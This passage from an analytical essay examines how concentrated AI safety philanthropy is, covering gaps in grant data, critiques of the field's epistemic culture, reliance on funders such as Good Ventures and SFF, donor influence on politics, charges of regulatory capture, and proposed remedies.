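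The study's labels also make the 83.1% figure hard to interpret. Just over half of the authors in the network were labeled mixed. Under the study's definitions, a pure safety author can't share a paper with a pure ethics author, because the shared paper would change at least one author's label. The figure must therefore use a looser definition, which the paper doesn't explain. It would be useful to know how much the figure changes under different definitions.

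The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, and it does not cover funding. Researchers could add funding by matching the authors to public grant lists. They could then remove everyone supported by one funder from the network and see whether it breaks up more than when they remove equally well-connected people with other funders. If it does, that funder is important to the exchange of ideas as well as to salaries.

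### What the public data leaves out

Grant databases miss some of the largest grants, including at least $240 million that Coefficient has announced. By mid-October, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund follows listed only $287 million for 2026. Using that figure for Coefficient and Manifund's forecasts for everyone else would put Coefficient's share at 25% instead of 54%. Published totals also change, so anyone calculating an index should record the date of the data. One fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, perhaps because Coefficient moved grants to another year or category.

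Smaller funders' records have similar gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, and BlueDot's searchable list covers only about 60% of the money it has given in rapid grants. Manifund's Trace database combines many of these sources and covers $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, some of which may be wrong, and that the totals for funders that don't report them are guesses. Trace is a useful place to start when looking up a grant, but a concentration index calculated from it would partly reflect those guesses.

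The law allows some of these gaps. Coefficient is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and a limited liability company doesn't have to list its grants in a public tax return as a private foundation does. Outsiders also can't calculate how much of an advocacy nonprofit's budget comes from one person. Anthropic chose to disclose its $40 million gift to one such nonprofit, Public First Action. That gift equals AISTOF's entire expected giving for 2026, and others of that size could be missing from every public total. Donors can choose to be more open, as SFF did when it published its $772,000 recommendation for the advocacy arm of CAIS.

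Informal influence leaves even less of a record. Coefficient Giving says its staff encourage strong grantees to propose larger budgets, more computing power and higher salaries. A database would show only the final grant, not who first suggested the plan. It also can't show projects a group never proposed because it expected its main funder to dislike them. At SFF, funders and evaluators are free to talk outside the formal process, so the published scores may not reflect everything that affected a decision.

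Researchers could study funders' influence by anonymously surveying grantees about which plans they had changed or dropped because of a funder. An organisation that none of the large funders supports would have to run the survey, because grantees might otherwise hold back out of concern for how a funder would react.

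## Judging whether concentrated influence does harm

A high Herfindahl index doesn't prove harm, because a funder that supplies half of a field's money might choose better grants than ten smaller funders would. Critics make four charges that each need different evidence: that people in the field think too narrowly, that its organisations depend too much on a main funder, that rich donors have too much power over public decisions, and that safety advocacy helps large AI companies.

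### Narrow thinking

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and methods whom policymakers treat as an authority. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover AI risk through free career advice, read more on a forum, win an essay prize and join a research group, and the same few donors might fund every step. Each stage favours people who already find the founding arguments convincing. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they shape what officials hear about AI.

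This explains how a mistaken belief could survive, but doesn't show that any particular belief is mistaken. The atmospheric scientists who helped bring about the treaty that protects the ozone layer also shared beliefs and methods, and they were right about the threat to it. The political scientist Peter Haas, who popularised the term "epistemic community", applied it to them.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attack the AI safety movement's founding beliefs. They trace both the movement and the pursuit of human-level AI to overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). They argue that these ideologies inherited ideas about intelligence and human improvement from the eugenics movement. Some textual support comes from Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which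 included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although Bostrom thought genetic change was too slow to matter. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build AI for specific tasks instead. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence would agree with much of this second argument.

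A field's history may help to explain which dangers it overlooks, though it can't show whether the field's ideas are true, and many people now worry about AI for reasons unrelated to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) looked for such gaps by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers and overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

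Part of this gap follows from how the papers were classified. The language models had to put each paper in a single class, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always count as ethics. The models also read only titles and abstracts. These choices don't explain as well why so few safety papers mention race even in passing. Companies' safety frameworks have similar priorities. Most set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Silva notes that Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

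In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the study of existential risk, argued that the field's leading approach rested on contested values, especially the belief that humanity should develop advanced technology and fill the future with as many good lives as possible. A person who holds those values may count a peaceful world that never develops further as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would miss its potential, but most people probably wouldn't. Cremer and Kemp recommended studying the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and giving many more people a say in which risks humanity takes.

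Defenders reply that members of a young field need shared questions and methods to build on one another's work. They add that the field's main claim has gained support far outside the original community. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and most of the people it invited didn't respond. Even so, thousands of AI researchers are a much broader group than the few donors and forums that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The survey supports the claim that the risk is serious, but not the field's beliefs about how to reduce it.

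Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that the field has also broadened to include governance and the safety of whole systems in response to its critics. But when they surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, they found that technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than other researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines. The gap may be larger in the field as a whole, because they recruited participants mainly through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together. Respondents said the main barriers to studies of human subjects were a lack of time, funding and access to participants, and donors could help with all of these.

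Shared mistakes are harder to notice when outsiders don't check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine seriously discussed their own limits, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group from the rest of AI research, where independent checks may be just as rare. The charge of narrow thinking is therefore stronger against the field's choice of topics and methods than against its claim that advanced AI is dangerous.

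### Dependence on a main funder

Few grantees would admit to softening their criticism or dropping a topic to please their main funder, so most of the evidence is testimony. After *Democratising Risk* appeared, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and Kemp that criticising leading figures in effective altruism could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Her account shows that some people feared retaliation, which can be enough to stop a criticism from being published, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have retaliated.

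In 2024 Good Ventures publicly withdrew from several areas that together received less than 5% of its annual giving, and stopped entering new ones by default. It didn't list the areas at the time, but people who followed its grants identified research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, and work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. These fields are so small that less than 5% of Good Ventures's budget can be most of their funding. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

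Moskovitz explained that he had limited time and energy to defend grants he didn't strongly believe in, and that the public holds a donor responsible for whatever grantees do later. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later backed Boudin. Moskovitz also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He hoped other donors would take over the areas he was leaving.

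Oliver Habryka, whose organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's funding for most of its programmes, thought the policy looked more like a blacklist than a change of priorities. He argued that the field had attracted some of its best people and donors by taking strange questions seriously, and that withdrawing funding would discourage careful thinking about such questions. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's description of how people felt, accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect but said he had not intended it.

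Later events give some support to both men. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. A couple's decisions had closed a small field's main source of money for more than a year and then reopened it. But other funders were interested too. According to Manifund, Longview has had a private fund for digital minds, although its web page has disappeared, and Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. Moskovitz is also helping to fund Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, even though Habryka told him in 2024 that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He would be unlikely to do this if he were determined to punish critics.

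The Survival and Flourishing Fund's withdrawal of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is harder to judge. SFF announced its recommendation on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it three days later, saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an earlier speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Manifund's account quotes SFF's explanation, which doesn't identify the statements, and includes no reply from Wentworth.

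Whether the withdrawal is evidence of harm depends on what the statements were. SFF's administrators refuse to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and few donors would object to that rule. If Wentworth had instead criticised SFF or its funders, the withdrawal would be direct evidence of the harm critics fear. SFF's explanation doesn't make clear which kind of statement it was. Other grantees therefore know that they can lose a grant over public remarks even after it is announced, but not which remarks would lead to that. Some will probably hold back more than they need to. SFF could reduce that effect by publishing a rule on grantees' conduct and citing the part a grantee broke.

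Depending on a donor can also make a group more independent of the companies it studies. Stan reports that Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident while funded by a grant from Coefficient. A group that needed OpenAI's money would have had more reason to be lenient. Whether this protection lasts depends partly on how much future funding comes from AI companies' shares.

### Private power over public decisions

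Even if donors choose well and tolerate criticism, nobody elected them. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of private power over public matters. A company that makes bad decisions loses customers and a politician loses votes, but a foundation can keep making them for decades. Taxpayers also subsidize donations. An American in the highest tax bracket who gives $1 million to a charity can save up to about $350,000 in federal tax, which the government can't spend.

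Reich would keep foundations, arguing that they can justify their power through discovery, which means paying for risky, long-term experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians find too slow. Governments can then adopt what works. Early AI safety funding fits this defence well, since few others would pay for the research in 2015 and government institutes now use some of the results. The defence is much weaker for election spending, because a super PAC that attacks a candidate is trying to decide who makes the law, and elected officials can't examine the result and decline to adopt it. Donors get no tax deduction for that spending, so Reich's objection to the subsidy doesn't apply, but his objection to donors' power applies even more strongly.

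Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can damage equality between citizens even when it does good. Donors may gain influence over decisions that citizens should make as equals, or treat recipients paternalistically by replacing the recipients' judgement with their own. On this view, a donor who secures a wise AI law has still done some wrong if the law passed because of the donor's wealth. The dispute about democracy therefore partly depends on the dispute about risk, because people who think the law prevents a catastrophe will usually accept the loss of equality, while those who doubt the risk will see no benefit to offset it.

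Safety donors often defend themselves by saying that industry lobbies on a far larger scale. In Britain, AI companies and their allies had hundreds of meetings with ministers for every one that ControlAI had. The gap is smaller in American elections, where Public First's network has raised well over half as much as Leading the Future. If safety groups matched the industry's spending, this defence would not justify spending more.

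The defence also doesn't fully answer Saunders-Hastings, because a contest between two groups of rich donors still gives other citizens little say. Those citizens benefit only if one group wants what they want. Most Americans want AI safety rules, so safety donors can more plausibly claim to promote the majority's view than their opponents can. That claim is weaker on details such as how often auditors should visit, which most voters have never been asked about.

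### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to control an industry end up serving companies within it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he believed was damaging startups. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, both prominent AI researchers, had made similar accusations about large AI companies in 2023.

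Capture could work through the fixed cost of obeying a law. Suppose every developer must spend $2 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it hurts small rivals more. Safety advocates could help the large company without knowing it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, since the Baptists disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers sold alcohol illegally. So even if safety advocates are sincere, Sacks could still be right.

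A better answer is that the main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't apply to smaller developers, so the small company in the example would escape most of the cost. Dario Amodei cited California's exemption in his reply to Sacks and added that Anthropic sells to many startups. The charge also doesn't fit other companies' behaviour well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although they would have benefited if its purpose had been to protect large developers. Safety donors also fund some groups that want to halt the development of superintelligence, which would be disastrous for Anthropic's business.

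These answers don't clear Anthropic entirely. It persuaded Wiener to weaken SB 1047 and later endorsed the milder SB 53. A company can gain from a mild law that makes a stricter one less likely. This kind of capture produces rules that are too weak, not the overly burdensome rules Sacks complained about.

Sacks's version of the charge would be more convincing if states adopted licensing. Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Established companies would gain more from influencing an agency that decides who may compete than from influencing a requirement to publish a safety plan. The charge is also stronger when a rule makes it hard to release a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), because small firms often build on free models. Anyone assessing the charge should therefore apply it to each proposal separately, by checking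 who would bear the proposal's costs and which companies asked for its exemptions.

### Tests and remedies

One test of a concentrated field is whether its critics can get funded. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One winner argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to hide harmful goals from their makers by default. Awarding a prize to a critic is a good sign, but the funder had invited the criticism, and a prize doesn't give a critic years of salary.

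Access to ordinary grants matters more. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's digest accept general applications, and those six expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls for certain kinds of work, so the share open to applicants is higher than 8%. For much of the remaining money, critics have to wait for a funder's staff to contact them, and staff most easily find people they already know.

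Another test is whether funders publish their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does well here. It has announced a total for each of its main rounds since late 2019, and it named nine of its twelve evaluators in 2025. But Wentworth no longer appears in its 2026 recommendations, so someone who read only that page wouldn't know that SFF had withdrawn a grant. It would be better to keep such grants on the list and mark them as withdrawn. Moskovitz has said that he explains less than he could because every published reason gives critics more to attack. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't tell a change of strategy from a personal dislike.

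Finally, independent funders should sometimes disagree. If a project that one funder rejects can get money from another, the first funder's mistakes do less damage. Digital minds research seems to pass this test, since other funders supported it or made it a priority. But looking only at successful grants leaves out the projects that nobody funded. If funders shared confidential lists of the projects they rejected, researchers could check whether critics of the main funders found money elsewhere less often than other rejected applicants did.

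Funders have tried or considered several remedies, with little evidence so far that they work.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's matching pledges | Reliance on one donor | Some recipients must raise outside money to collect the full pledge, but this may not widen their support for long |
| A second funder in SFF's main round | One donor's control of a round | The round grew, but the new funder was Moskovitz, already the field's largest donor |
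| SFF's fairness track | Narrow choice of topics | It received $8.02 million in 2026, about 13% of the round |
| SFF's panel of outside organisations | Harmful grants that evaluators miss | It has no vote, and SFF has not named five of its nine members |
| A conference for both safety and ethics researchers | Separation between the two fields | It attracts both groups, but technical researchers still collaborate less across disciplines |
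| An independent endowment | A donor's power to withdraw | Moskovitz considered one but did not proceed |

The fairness track gives people outside the usual safety community control over funding. Its evaluators in 2025 included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who have studied the divide between safety and ethics and argue that the two fields should work more closely together. Whether the track changes the field depends on what its grantees produce and whether safety researchers use that work. The conference is the annual meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The Future of Life Institute gave the association $1.95 million in 2025, which shows that at least one funder worried about catastrophe will pay for contact with its critics.

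SFF could measure the effect of its matching pledges fairly easily. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists a more diverse funding landscape and more independent grantees among the programme's aims. SFF could count each recipient's donors before the pledge and two years after it, then compare the change with that for similar grantees that received ordinary grants. If the matched groups attracted new donors who kept giving after the match ended, the pledges would have made them more independent. If the new donors left, or had moved their gifts from other safety groups, the programme would have achieved much less than the matched totals suggest.

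An endowment is the only remedy in the table that would have protected grantees from a withdrawal like the one in 2024. A donor would give a large sum once to a legally independent grantmaker and could not take it back. Moskovitz proposed something similar, but his staff convinced him that the public would still blame him for the endowment's grants, as it had over Boudin. He left open returning to the idea if the field failed to attract other large donors. An endowment would suit a donor who can tolerate being blamed for other people's choices.
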